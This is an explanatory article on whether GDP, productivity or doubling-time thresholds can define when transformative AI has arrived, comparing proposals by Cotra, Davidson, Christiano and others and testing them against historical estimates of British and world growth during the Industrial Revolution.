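# Can economic and social indices define when transformative AI has arrived?

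## What is transformative AI, and how is economic output measured?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that causes a change comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Researchers and grant-makers use the term to discuss how much AI might change the world without first settling how intelligent or human-like the machines are. Because the definition depends on the size of the change, many writers have tried to quantify it, usually as a rate of economic growth. Under an output-based definition, transformative AI has arrived when a measure of economic output or productivity passes a stated value. Whether such a definition can work depends at least as much on economic statistics as on AI.

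### A definition by effect

The definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky's (2016) blog post *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He was preparing readers for a decision by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Karnofsky judged causes by how many people they affect and how deeply, and he thought it worth starting by asking whether a cause could compare with the most significant developments in history. He expected that most could not, but he thought AI might compare with the coming of agriculture and the coming of industry.

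He defined the term by effect because a definition based on ability would have excluded cases that mattered to him. An AI system might read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did, yet lack most human abilities. A large advance in surveillance might also qualify, depending on its consequences. Defining the term by effect also let him set aside the question of whether machines could be conscious.

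Karnofsky admitted that the short definition leaves a great deal to judgment, so he added a more detailed one. Under it, AI is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some technology that later gets the main credit for a transition on that scale.
- AI systems could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or over half of world wages.
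- An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of the transition itself.

Karnofsky meant this list to help people judge later whether transformative AI had been developed. But the items on science and jobs describe what AI systems *could* do, and a system can have an ability for years before it comes into wide use. So an engineer testing the systems and an economist measuring output could both apply his list and reach opposite conclusions.

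Most readers took Open Philanthropy's definition to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences, which is a far smaller change than the organisation had in mind. To show the scale it meant, a later note by the organisation charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than the change around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. The organisation saw at least a 10% chance that someone would develop transformative AI by 2036, but it did not necessarily expect the full effect by then. It compared this to 1810, when the eventual impact of industrialisation may already have been more or less guaranteed although most of it had yet to happen. "Arrival" can therefore mean the date when the change becomes more or less guaranteed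 or the date when its effects become visible, and these could be decades apart.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the better-known term, and it describes what a system can do. The OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles, describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems on ten mental abilities such as reasoning and memory. The score deliberately excludes economic value, because a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. *Transformative AI*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki for AI safety researchers, also distinguishes capabilities from effects.

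In practice the line blurs. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines the term as AI that lets machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans, and then cites Karnofsky's wording as if it came to the same thing. (By either wording, the paper holds, the transformation has not yet occurred.)

### Why people want a number

"Comparable to the industrial revolution" is a hard phrase to apply. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared four definitions of transformative AI and judged all of them somewhat ambiguous. One refers to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without specifying how radical. They point out that people use the term for different claims: that AI will permanently alter one important domain, as nuclear weapons altered warfare; that it will spread through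 the whole economy, as electricity did; or that it will change the nature of civilisation. They argue that this ambiguity makes it harder to forecast AI or even to discuss possible futures clearly.

Suppose two people bet on whether transformative AI will exist by 2036. Under Karnofsky's detailed definition, each would decide by their own judgment, so the loser could always dispute the result. A published growth figure would settle the bet if both had agreed beforehand to use it as the test.

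People who build scenarios also need numbers. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) simulates a future in which AI sets off a new industrial revolution, and it bases the increase in growth on how world output per person changed in earlier revolutions. Annual growth rose from 0.54% to 1.20% with the second industrial revolution, which began around 1870, and from 1.20% to 2.50% with the digital revolution after 1970. The paper uses a factor of about 2.3, which would raise today's world growth of roughly 3% a year to about 7%. Other writers start from the same historical comparison and arrive at 30%, and Open Philanthropy's note treats the second and third industrial revolutions as much smaller than the change it describes. The phrase "a new industrial revolution" therefore covers growth rates that differ by a factor of about four.

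The most demanding use is in policy. A governance trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that sets off a legal, contractual or policy response. For example, a legislature might set a new tax on AI companies to start once national economic growth passes a certain rate. A wrong or late number does more harm here than in a bet, because people's obligations depend on it.

### Output, prices and productivity

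Most proposed numbers build on gross domestic product (GDP), the monetary value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Only final goods and services count, which prevents double counting. If a miller sells flour for $1 and a baker turns it into a loaf that sells for $3, GDP rises by $3, not $4. In Callen's *Gross Domestic Product*, a primer from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), a loaf that a baker makes for a customer adds to GDP, but the same loaf made for the baker's family does not. GDP does include some things without a market price, such as the education and defence that governments provide.

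Economic output also includes investment, whether or not the new equipment later proves productive. A boom in building data centres therefore raises world output before the AI inside them has made anyone more productive. This is already happening on a modest scale. In *IMF上调2026年世界经济增长预期至3.1%*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Geng and Liu (2026) relay the IMF's view that the AI investment boom had lifted some economies enough to offset the drag on others from conflict in the Middle East.

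Nominal GDP values output at current prices, while real GDP removes the effect of price changes to track quantities. If a bakery sells 100 loaves at $2 one year and 100 loaves at $3 the next, its nominal output has grown by 50% but its real output hasn't changed. The correction matters even when inflation is fairly low. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Aggregate demand and the multiplier model* charts the British economy from 1980 to 2022 and shows real GDP growing much more slowly than nominal GDP. All serious growth thresholds refer to real output, because inflation alone could meet a nominal one.

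To make the correction, statisticians use a price index, which compares the cost of a set of goods with its cost in a base year. If a basket of shopping cost $200 in the base year and costs $206 now, the index has gone from 100 to 103. To find real growth, they divide the ratio of new to old nominal GDP by the ratio of new to old prices. If nominal GDP rises 5% and prices rise 3%, real GDP rises about 1.9%, because 1.05 / 1.03 ≈ 1.019. An economy has millions of goods, some getting cheaper while others get more expensive, so statisticians have to decide how much each price counts.

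Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of the goods and services that the world produces in a year. Adding countries together requires converting their output to a common currency, using either market exchange rates or purchasing-power-parity (PPP) rates. Market rates are the ones that banks quote. PPP rates adjust for what money buys locally, because a haircut costs much less in Bishkek than in New York. The choice affects both the size of GWP and its growth rate. According to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), world output in 2025 was about $118 trillion at market rates and $210 trillion at PPP. Real growth that year was 2.9% with market-rate weights and 3.4% with PPP weights, which give more influence to poorer countries, many of which are growing fast.

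Some definitions use productivity instead of output. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* explains it with three companies that dig trenches. Alice has ten workers and digs a mile a day. Bob also digs a mile a day, with two workers and an excavator that costs as much as eight workers. Bob's output per worker is five times Alice's, but his TFP is the same because his combined inputs cost as much as hers. Carlos has the same crew and machine as Bob but digs a mile and a half a day, so his TFP is 50% higher.

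Output can be written as Q = A × f(K, L), where K is capital, L is labour and A is total factor productivity (TFP). Economists can't observe A directly, so they infer it from the growth in output that measured inputs don't explain. If output grows by 3% and combined inputs by 2%, TFP has grown by about 1%. This remainder includes new technology but also, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, economies of scale, better management and the movement of resources between uses. An economy that grew very fast by building more and more machines, each as productive as the last, would therefore pass a test for transformative AI based on GDP but could fail one based on TFP.

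Governments already use productivity figures in spending decisions. The US Department of Health and Human Services, for example, uses total factor productivity (TFP) to adjust benefits under Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly serves older people.

### From growth rates to doubling times

Some writers state their threshold as a growth rate and others as the time output takes to double. The two are interchangeable so long as growth stays constant. If output grows at a rate g each year, then after T years it has multiplied by (1 + g)^T. Setting this equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

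T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

For 3% growth, this is 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Output after ten years, if it starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years | 1.3 |
| 30% | about 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

The top row roughly matches the present world. In October, the IMF forecast growth of 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At that pace, output doubles in a little under 23 years. One year of 30% growth would increase output as much as almost nine years at 3%.

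The formula can be rearranged to give the annual growth rate that a doubling time implies: g = 2^(1/T) − 1. Doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7.2% a year, sustained for the whole decade. A single year of 30% growth can meet a threshold stated as an annual rate, even if growth then falls back to 3% and leaves output far short of double. A doubling criterion is harder to meet by accident, but observers must wait for the doubling to finish.

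Small differences in measurement also affect estimates of how quickly output will double. World output would double in about 21 years at the PPP-weighted growth rate for 2025 and in about 24 years at the market-weighted rate. The two rates differ only in the exchange rates used to add up countries' output.

### Composite indices and three problems

An alternative to measuring output is a composite index, which combines several indicators into one number. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for example, combines income per person with measures of health and education. In 2008, the European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a handbook that recommends such indices for concepts that no single indicator can capture. "A change as large as the industrial revolution" seems to be such a concept. The handbook also warns that a badly built index can mislead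 policymakers and invite simplistic conclusions.

GDP and composite indices share three known problems, and an index meant to show when transformative AI has arrived must address all three.

Any composite index depends on how much weight each part gets. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, give each of the ten abilities in their AGI score a weight of 10%, which they call one of many possible choices. They add that a system with no long-term memory could still score 90% overall, even though it would be badly impaired. GDP also has weights, but they come from prices, which AI may change a great deal.

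Lag is the delay between an event and a reliable figure for it. Statisticians need time to collect data, and they revise what they first publish. In April 2026 the IMF estimated that the world economy grew 3.4% in 2025, but by October, Geng and Liu report, its estimate was 3.5%. A difference of 0.1 percentage points is harmless in a news report, but it could be decisive if a law or contract depended on the exact figure.

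Nonmarket effects are gains and harms that nobody buys or sells, so GDP does not count them directly. Callen mentions environmental damage, noise and lost leisure. With AI, GDP could leave out larger effects, good or bad. A free AI tutor that teaches a child to read adds almost nothing to measured output at the time. The surveillance in Karnofsky's third description may not add much either, yet it could transform a country's politics while its GDP kept growing at 3%.

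## Which output thresholds have been proposed, and what would each require?

Proposed thresholds range from a tripling of productivity growth to a doubling of world output in a single year. Some were meant to define transformative AI, others to define "explosive" growth, and one to settle an argument about how sudden the change would be. Any of them could serve as a test of arrival, but they would give different dates.

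### Tenfold growth, assuming full use

The most familiar threshold comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. It defines transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, assuming people use it "everywhere that it would be economically profitable to use it". Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, says this seems to have become the standard definition, but objects that people could lose control of the outcome before growth speeds up at all.

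Cotra took the factor of ten from the Industrial Revolution. By her figures, growth in gross world product (GWP) rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. The world economy now grows at roughly 2–3% a year, so a tenfold acceleration means 20–30%. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with Filan, she described this acceleration as the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. The two versions nearly agree. Doubling in 25 years takes growth of 2.8% a year, and ten times that is 28%, while doubling in two and a half years takes 32%.

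A threshold set as a multiple of current growth depends on the baseline. With the IMF's growth figures for 2025, ten times current growth is 29% if countries are weighted at market exchange rates and 34% if they are weighted by purchasing power. The choice of baseline can make a much larger difference. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarises a simulation by the economists Korinek and Suh in which AI automates all work within 20 years and growth rises roughly tenfold, to about 18% a year. If the whole world followed that path, it would meet a tenfold threshold but fall well short of a 30% one.

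The clause about profitable use is harder to apply than the number. It lets software count as transformative even if laws, habits or secrecy prevent most of its use, which fits Cotra's aim of describing what AI could do to the world without specifying what form it takes. But national accounts record the sales and investments that took place. They don't measure how fast the economy would have grown if the software had been put to every profitable use.

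An economist could try to estimate it by first working out which tasks the software can do and what it costs compared with people. She would then have to decide which uses are profitable, but that depends on prices, which would change as firms adopted the software. If millions of firms replaced their accountants, accountants' pay would fall and the price of computing might rise, so replacing them might no longer be profitable. She would also have to separate a one-off gain from lasting growth. Full adoption might make the economy 40% larger over a few years and then leave it growing at 3% again.

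Profitable technology could realistically go unused. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe two relevant chapters of their conference volume. In one, managers initially underuse genius-level AI because they designed their workflows to avoid needing a genius. In the other, physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption limit the speed of innovation, however intelligent the AI is.

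*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, has separate parameters for the fraction of tasks that AI affects and for how widely people use it. With such a model, an economist could set usage at the highest profitable level and calculate the resulting growth. But the result would depend on the model, and according to the same paper, published estimates of AI's future impact on productivity span orders of magnitude. Two careful economists could therefore study the same AI system at the same time and disagree about whether it was transformative.

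Cotra also made her own forecast without output figures, by estimating when someone could afford the computation to train a single model that would be transformative if people deployed copies of it everywhere. She called this a proxy because several specialised models might together transform the economy sooner, and a shortage of training data might cause a delay. Her date therefore marks when the training run becomes affordable, and faster growth would come later.

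### Growth of 30% a year

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) also uses a 30% threshold, defining "explosive growth" as GWP growth of more than 30% a year. Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's, wanted to know whether economics gave strong reasons to dismiss her forecast, which put the chance of transformative AI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100.

The 30% threshold continues a historical pattern. Annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. A naive extrapolation gives 30% growth within a few decades. Davidson weighed this against the steady growth of roughly 2% a year in output per person in the richest economies over about 150 years.

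Davidson restated Cotra's definition as AI that drives GWP to grow at about 20–30% a year, leaving out the clause about profitable use. He reasoned that strong grounds for expecting 3% growth until 2100 would rule out transformative AI this century. That follows from his wording but not from Cotra's, under which transformative software could exist for decades while governments kept it off the market and growth stayed at 3%.

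In Davidson's account, AI would have to restart an old feedback loop for growth to reach 30%. Until about 1880, more output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. The loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI systems could replace people in both production and research, extra output could pay for more AI systems, as it once supported more people. Davidson took seriously the objection that a few tasks nobody could automate might still limit growth. In the survey he examined, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average below 5% a year up to 2100, although the survey didn't prompt them to consider advanced AI. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain.

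A single year of growth above 30% meets Davidson's threshold. *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, uses a stricter version that requires growth of at least ten times the past century's annual rate for at least a decade. The debater who proposed this definition put the chance of such growth at 65% once AI automates the vast majority of the tasks that people now do, and his opponent put it at 10% to 20%. Requiring a decade rules out flukes such as a rebound after a war, but it also means that nobody could confirm explosive growth until ten years after it began.

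### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a doubling criterion for a different purpose, to make precise a dispute about "takeoff". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he counts a takeoff as slow if the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Elsewhere he added a similar condition, that an eight-year doubling come before a two-year one. He considered world output a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages.

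AI Impacts, a research group, contrasts the meaning of "slow" in Christiano's test with its meaning in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a moderate one lasts months or years. To double in four years, output must grow by an average of 18.9% a year, about six times the present rate. Growth in Korinek and Suh's simulation falls just short of this, since four years at 18% multiply output by 1.94.

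In Christiano's test, the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise the test would not separate slow takeoffs from fast ones. Suppose growth runs at 3% a year for many years and then jumps to 100% for a year. Output doubles in that last year, so it also doubles over the four years ending then, and the two doublings finish at the same moment. The test should count this as a fast takeoff.

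The outcome also depends on how quickly AI's share of the economy grows. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* raises the possibility that AI improves gradually but has no major effect on the economy until it is close to transformative. GDP would then change suddenly even though technological progress was slow. In a reply, a commenter calculated the threshold for the case where AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that world output is the sum of AI's output and people's output.

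Suppose human output is 1 and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, raising the total from 2 to 4. In the four years before that, AI output grew from almost nothing to 1, and the total roughly doubled. A little growth in human output makes it a full doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 0.125 to 1.25. The total grew by only about an eighth in the four years before that, so the takeoff doesn't count as slow. Under these assumptions, a takeoff is slow if AI output grows less than about threefold each year.

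Observers can use Christiano's test to identify which kind of takeoff is happening, but it gives no date for the arrival of transformative AI unless someone picks one of the two doublings as the threshold. The test would also give no answer if Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who disagrees with Christiano, is right. He expects growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, in which case neither doubling would happen.

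### Three to five times the usual productivity growth

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025; published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026) uses productivity instead of output. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), it defines transformative AI as AI that raises growth in total factor productivity (TFP) to at least 3 to 5 times its historical averages. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal suggest that AI could do this by leading to radically new goods or production processes, making cognitive labour far more abundant, or creating new kinds of economic organisation.

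This is a much lower bar than Davidson's. Suppose TFP has grown by 1% a year on average, so that the threshold is 3–5%. If the workforce stays the same size, capital earns a third of income, and capital grows as fast as output, output grows 1.5 times as fast as TFP. That comes to 4.5–7.5% a year, at most a quarter of Davidson's 30%.

The definition's "at least 3 to 5 times" leaves it unclear whether a fourfold rise would qualify, and average TFP growth depends on the country and the period. If the average were 0.5% a year instead of 1%, the threshold would fall to 1.5–2.5%, which a country could plausibly reach for a few years without any transformation.

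Agrawal and colleagues used another definition, based on ability, for their conference volume. They asked contributors to assume a technology like the "country of geniuses in a data center" imagined by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It would consist of millions of systems at least as capable as the world's brightest minds in virtually all cognitive fields, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. This definition suited the volume because the contributors had to work out how such a technology would affect the economy.

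### Grades of transformation

In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) proposed grades of transformative AI without numerical thresholds. They consider irreversible change in some important part of society to be the core of a transformation. They reserve "radically transformative AI" for change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, which is what Karnofsky meant by transformative AI. They use plain "transformative AI" for change comparable to the effect of a single technology, such as electricity or the internal combustion engine.

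They divide the lower grade into AI that changes one important domain, as drone swarms might change warfare, and AI that changes most of society. They also rate a change by how many areas of life it affects, how basic those areas are, and how large and sudden the change is. Nuclear weapons changed relations between great powers fundamentally and suddenly, but affected far fewer areas of life than steam power did.

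In this scheme, measures of human progress move unusually only in cases of extreme transformation. An output threshold could therefore detect radically transformative AI at best, and it might miss AI that permanently changed warfare or policing. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also point out that transformative technologies came before each past radical transformation, as plant domestication came before agricultural civilisation and steam power before industrial society. If AI follows the same pattern, transformative AI could give some warning of radically transformative AI, but only if people recognised the transformative AI by something other than output.

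### What each definition measures

| Proposal | Quantity | Threshold | Use of AI | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | World growth rate | 10 times current growth | Hypothetical | Not stated |
| Davidson | World growth rate | Over 30% a year | Actual | One year |
| Asterisk | Economic growth rate | 10 times the past century's rate | Actual | At least ten years |
| Christiano | Doubling time of output | Four years, before any one-year doubling | Actual | Four years |
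| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | TFP growth rate | 3 to 5 times historical averages | Actual | Not stated |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | Irreversible social change | Comparison with past technologies | Actual | Not stated |

All the numerical proposals in the table use rates of change. This includes the doubling criteria, because doubling output within a fixed time requires a certain average growth rate. A test could instead use a level alone, as OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly did when they tied artificial general intelligence to $100 billion in profit. A fixed level of world output would be a poor test, because ordinary growth would eventually reach it. At 3% a year, the world economy would be ten times its present size in about 78 years, even without AI.

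Absolute thresholds are simpler to apply than multiples, which require choosing a baseline and then freezing it. If the baseline were a rolling average of the previous five years, it would rise as growth accelerated, and growth might never reach ten times the baseline.

### One path, several dates

Suppose world output starts at 100, its growth rate rises from 3% to 100% over nine years, and everyone has exact figures at the end of each year.

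| Year | Growth | Output at end of year | Multiple of output four years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103 | – |
| 2 | 5% | 108 | – |
| 3 | 8% | 117 | – |
| 4 | 13% | 132 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 20% | 158 | 1.54 |
| 6 | 30% | 206 | 1.90 |
| 7 | 45% | 299 | 2.56 |
| 8 | 70% | 508 | 3.85 |
| 9 | 100% | 1,015 | 6.41 |

Growth first exceeds three times its starting rate in year 4 and five times its starting rate in year 5. It reaches 30%, ten times the starting rate, in year 6. Davidson's threshold is "more than" 30%, so on a strict reading it is met in year 7. The first four-year doubling ends with year 7, since output over years 4 to 7 multiplies by 1.13 × 1.20 × 1.30 × 1.45 ≈ 2.56. The first one-year doubling comes in year 9. By Christiano's test this is a slow takeoff, and observers would know that by the end of year 7.

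The one-year doubling comes five years after growth triples, and world output grows almost eightfold in between. If a law imposed new duties on AI companies when transformative AI arrived, those duties could begin when the economy was a third larger than today's or ten times larger, depending on the definition.

The table doesn't show when the threshold of Brynjolfsson and colleagues would be met, because productivity growth can't be calculated from output growth alone. If combined inputs of labour and capital grew by 2% every year, TFP growth would be about 1% in year 1 and 3% in year 2, so it would triple two years before output growth did. But if firms built machines so fast that inputs grew by 11% in year 4, TFP growth that year would be under 2%, and the threshold would not be met even though output grew by 13%.

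Cotra's definition could give an even earlier date. If the software behind this boom existed in year 1 and firms then took years to adopt it, transformative AI would have arrived by then, when growth was still 3%. At the other extreme, Asterisk's decade of tenfold growth would begin in year 6 and end in year 15 at the earliest.

The dates are so far apart because growth in this example accelerates gradually. If growth jumped from 3% to 100% in a single year, that year would meet the thresholds for tripled growth, 30% growth and a one-year doubling.

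## Would a growth threshold have detected the Industrial Revolution?

The definition of transformative AI uses the Industrial Revolution as a yardstick, so a threshold for detecting transformative AI should arguably detect the Industrial Revolution too. No absolute growth threshold now in use would have detected it. Thresholds set as a multiple of past growth do better, but the dates they give vary by a century or more depending on the baseline.

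Historians usually date the British Industrial Revolution from about 1760 to 1830. Nobody calculated GDP at the time, so historians reconstructed it much later from scattered records. Their estimates of its growth rate have fallen considerably since the 1960s.

### How the British figures changed

Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole produced the first widely used figures in *British Economic Growth, 1688–1959* (1962). They had little direct evidence of eighteenth-century output, so they relied on proxies. Harley explains in *Foundations of British Quantitative Economic History* that they based the trend for farming and services mainly on population, and these sectors made up nearly three-quarters of their index in 1700. For the manufactures that Britain traded, they added up imports and exports.

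Growth in their index speeds up in the 1740s and again in the 1780s and 1790s. But the first acceleration comes from faster population growth and the second from faster growth in trade, so neither is independent evidence that output sped up. Harley also found that the book's manufacturing index, which more than doubled between 1770 and 1800, was inconsistent with its separate estimates for textiles, which rose by only a third even though textiles were a very fast-growing industry.

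In 1981 the economic historian Charles Feinstein used Deane and Cole's output figures to estimate productivity. In this version, output grew by 1.1% a year from 1760 to 1800 and by 2.7% a year from 1801 to 1831, which looks like a sudden break.

Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley then revised the growth estimates downwards. *Factor prices and productivity growth during the British industrial revolution* (Antràs and Voth, 2003) gives two main reasons. Crafts found that Deane and Cole had used an unsuitable price index to convert money incomes into real output, and Harley found that older figures for industrial production, especially Walther Hoffmann's, gave too much weight to cotton.

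*British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870* (Broadberry and van Leeuwen, 2010) explains Hoffmann's mistake. He had data for industries that made up only 56% of industrial output, so he raised all their weights proportionally to total 100%. This assumes that the missing industries grew as fast as the measured ones did on average. But the measured industries included cotton and iron, which grew much faster than the rest of industry, and his method roughly doubled their influence. Crafts and Harley instead raised only the weights of the measured industries other than cotton and iron.

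Suppose, for example, that cotton and iron make up 12% of industry and grow by 8% a year, while everything else grows by 1%. Industry as a whole then grows by about 1.8% a year. Hoffmann's method gives cotton and iron a weight of 12/56, or 21%, which raises measured growth to 2.5%.

Using new indices, Harley found in *British Industrialization Before 1841* (1982) that industry had grown about a third more slowly than existing estimates indicated. Historians had estimated mid-eighteenth-century industrial output by working backwards from better-known later levels, so slower growth meant that this output had been nearly twice as high as they thought. Cotton was growing extremely fast, but Harley cites an estimate for 1783 by a contemporary, David Macpherson, in which it made up just under 2% of industrial output, excluding building, food and drink.

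Broadberry and van Leeuwen later produced the first annual GDP series for Great Britain from 1700 to 1870. The table compares their growth rates with the older ones.

| Period | Feinstein, from Deane and Cole | Crafts and Harley | Annual series of 2010 | Annual series, per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | – | 0.69% | 0.63% | 0.31% |
| 1760–1780 | 1.1% (1760–1800) | 0.64% | 0.81% | 0.19% |
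| 1780–1801 | 1.1% (1760–1800) | 1.38% | 1.54% | 0.56% |
| 1801–1830 | 2.7% (1801–1831) | 1.90% | 1.69% | 0.25% |
| 1830–1870 | 2.5% (1831–1860) | 2.5% (1831–1860) | 2.40% | 1.22% |

In the newest series, growth rose gradually for more than a century and was fastest after the conventional end date of the Industrial Revolution. Most of the growth between 1801 and 1830 came from population growth of 1.43% a year. Output per head grew more slowly in those years than before 1760.

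The new machines reached little of the economy, which makes the slow growth less surprising. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) reports that steam power added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830.

Some historians still dispute the low figures. Peter Temin argued that if only a few industries had become more productive, Britain would have imported most other manufactures, yet it exported them. Crafts and Harley replied with a trade model in which slow, concentrated progress was compatible with those exports. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected to relying on national totals at all, because they thought the revolutionary changes were in population, regional specialisation, the organisation of work and the labour of women and children.

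Antràs and Voth tested the low figures using wages, land rents and the return on capital instead of output. If all of these rise faster than prices, the economy must be getting more from each unit of input. They too found slow productivity growth. Crafts later revised the estimates to reflect new evidence that Britain was more industrialised in the mid-eighteenth century than earlier work had assumed, but the overall picture did not change. Research continues, and *Reassessing Productivity and Technological Change in British Cotton Spinning* uses the accounts of fourteen firms to measure productivity in an industry whose performance it describes as still poorly quantified.

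### Thresholds applied to Britain

British growth never came close to an absolute threshold, whichever side of the historians' dispute is right. Davidson's test requires growth of more than 30% a year, and Christiano's four-year doubling requires an average of 18.9%. In the newest series, growth was 1.69% a year for 1801–1830, a rate that doubles output in 41 years. The estimate based on Deane and Cole is 2.7%, which doubles output in 26 years.

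Lowering the threshold would not help. A threshold of 1.5% a year would have detected the Industrial Revolution, but the world economy now exceeds that in an ordinary year, growing at about 3%. Growth rates also, oddly, rank Britain's post-war boom far above the Industrial Revolution. Crafts estimates that British output grew by 3.36% a year between 1950 and 1973, about twice as fast as between 1801 and 1830. Total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 2.44% a year in the later period and 0.19% in the earlier one.

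A threshold of ten times past growth would also have missed the Industrial Revolution, though a multiple seems fairer than a fixed rate because 1.69% was fast for its time. Ten times the British growth rate of 1700–1760 is 6.3%, and growth in 1830–1870 was less than four times the 1700–1760 rate.

A test that requires growth to triple can be met, but the date depends on how one calculates growth. Comparing single years can mislead, because 1760 might fall in a boom and 1830 in a slump, so Broadberry and van Leeuwen also calculated growth between ten-year averages. By that method, growth tripled from 0.52% a year before the 1760s to 1.66% between the 1780s and the first decade of the 1800s. With single years, growth in 1780–1801 was only 2.4 times the earlier rate, and it did not triple until after 1830. The same data can therefore put the date near the start of the classic Industrial Revolution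 or after its end.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues set a productivity threshold of at least 3 to 5 times the historical average. Whether the Industrial Revolution meets it depends on which of the estimates listed by Antràs and Voth is right. Feinstein estimated that TFP growth rose from 0.2% a year in 1760–1800 to 1.3% in 1801–1831, which is 6.5 times as fast and clearly passes. Crafts and Harley estimated a rise from 0.1% to 0.35%, or 3.5 times, which passes at the low end of the threshold and fails at the high end. But if their 0.1% is a rounded figure, the true value could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, and the multiple anywhere from about 2 to 7.

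An index of industry alone would have given a stronger signal. In Broadberry and van Leeuwen's series, industrial output grew by 0.49% a year in 1700–1760 and by 2.18% in 1780–1801, more than four times as fast. But an observer would have had to know in advance to watch industry, and in 1760 might reasonably have chosen farming, which employed far more people than cotton did.

### Thresholds applied to the world

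Most proposed thresholds use world output, and Britain was a small part of the world. The longest series comes from the economist Bradford DeLong, who estimated world output per head from ancient times to 2000. Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* uses it as one of several measures of human well-being. In 1990 international dollars, a unit that adjusts for price differences between countries, output per head stayed between about 90 and 200 until 1800. It then rose to 300 in 1850, 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000.

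On a chart the change is enormous. The fluctuations of the previous two thousand years look like a flat line beside it. Yet the annual growth rates are small:

- From 1800 to 1850, growth averaged about 0.8% a year, if output per head was 200 in 1800.
- From 1850 to 1900, it averaged about 1.65%.
- From 1900 to 2000, it averaged about 2.3%.

Growth in total output also includes population growth. The world's population roughly quadrupled in the twentieth century, growing by about 1.4% a year, so total output grew by about 3.7% a year and doubled roughly every 19 years. Output per head rose more than thirtyfold in two centuries because moderate growth lasted so long, but growth did not average even a fifth of Davidson's threshold over any of these periods.

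The tenfold test is easier to pass here, because growth before 1800 was close to zero. Cotra took her factor of ten from this acceleration, so the Industrial Revolution passes the test, as expected. The date at which it passes depends on the baseline. The table applies four baselines to DeLong's figures for output per head.

| Baseline | Annual growth | Ten times that | First period to reach it |
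|---|---|---|---|
| World output per head rising from 90 to 200 over 1,800 years | 0.04% | 0.4% | 1800–1850 |
| Cotra's figure for world output before 1700 | 0.1% | 1% | 1850–1900 |
| English output per head, 1270–1700 | 0.2% | 2% | 1900–2000 |
| World output per head, 1800–1850 | 0.8% | 8% | None by 2000 |

The English figure of 0.2% comes from *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2010). England may be a poor guide to the world, but 0.2% is not an absurd guess for growth before industry. Nobody living at the time would have noticed the difference between 0.04% and 0.2%, yet using the higher rate moves the date a growth threshold would give for the Industrial Revolution from the early nineteenth century to the twentieth.

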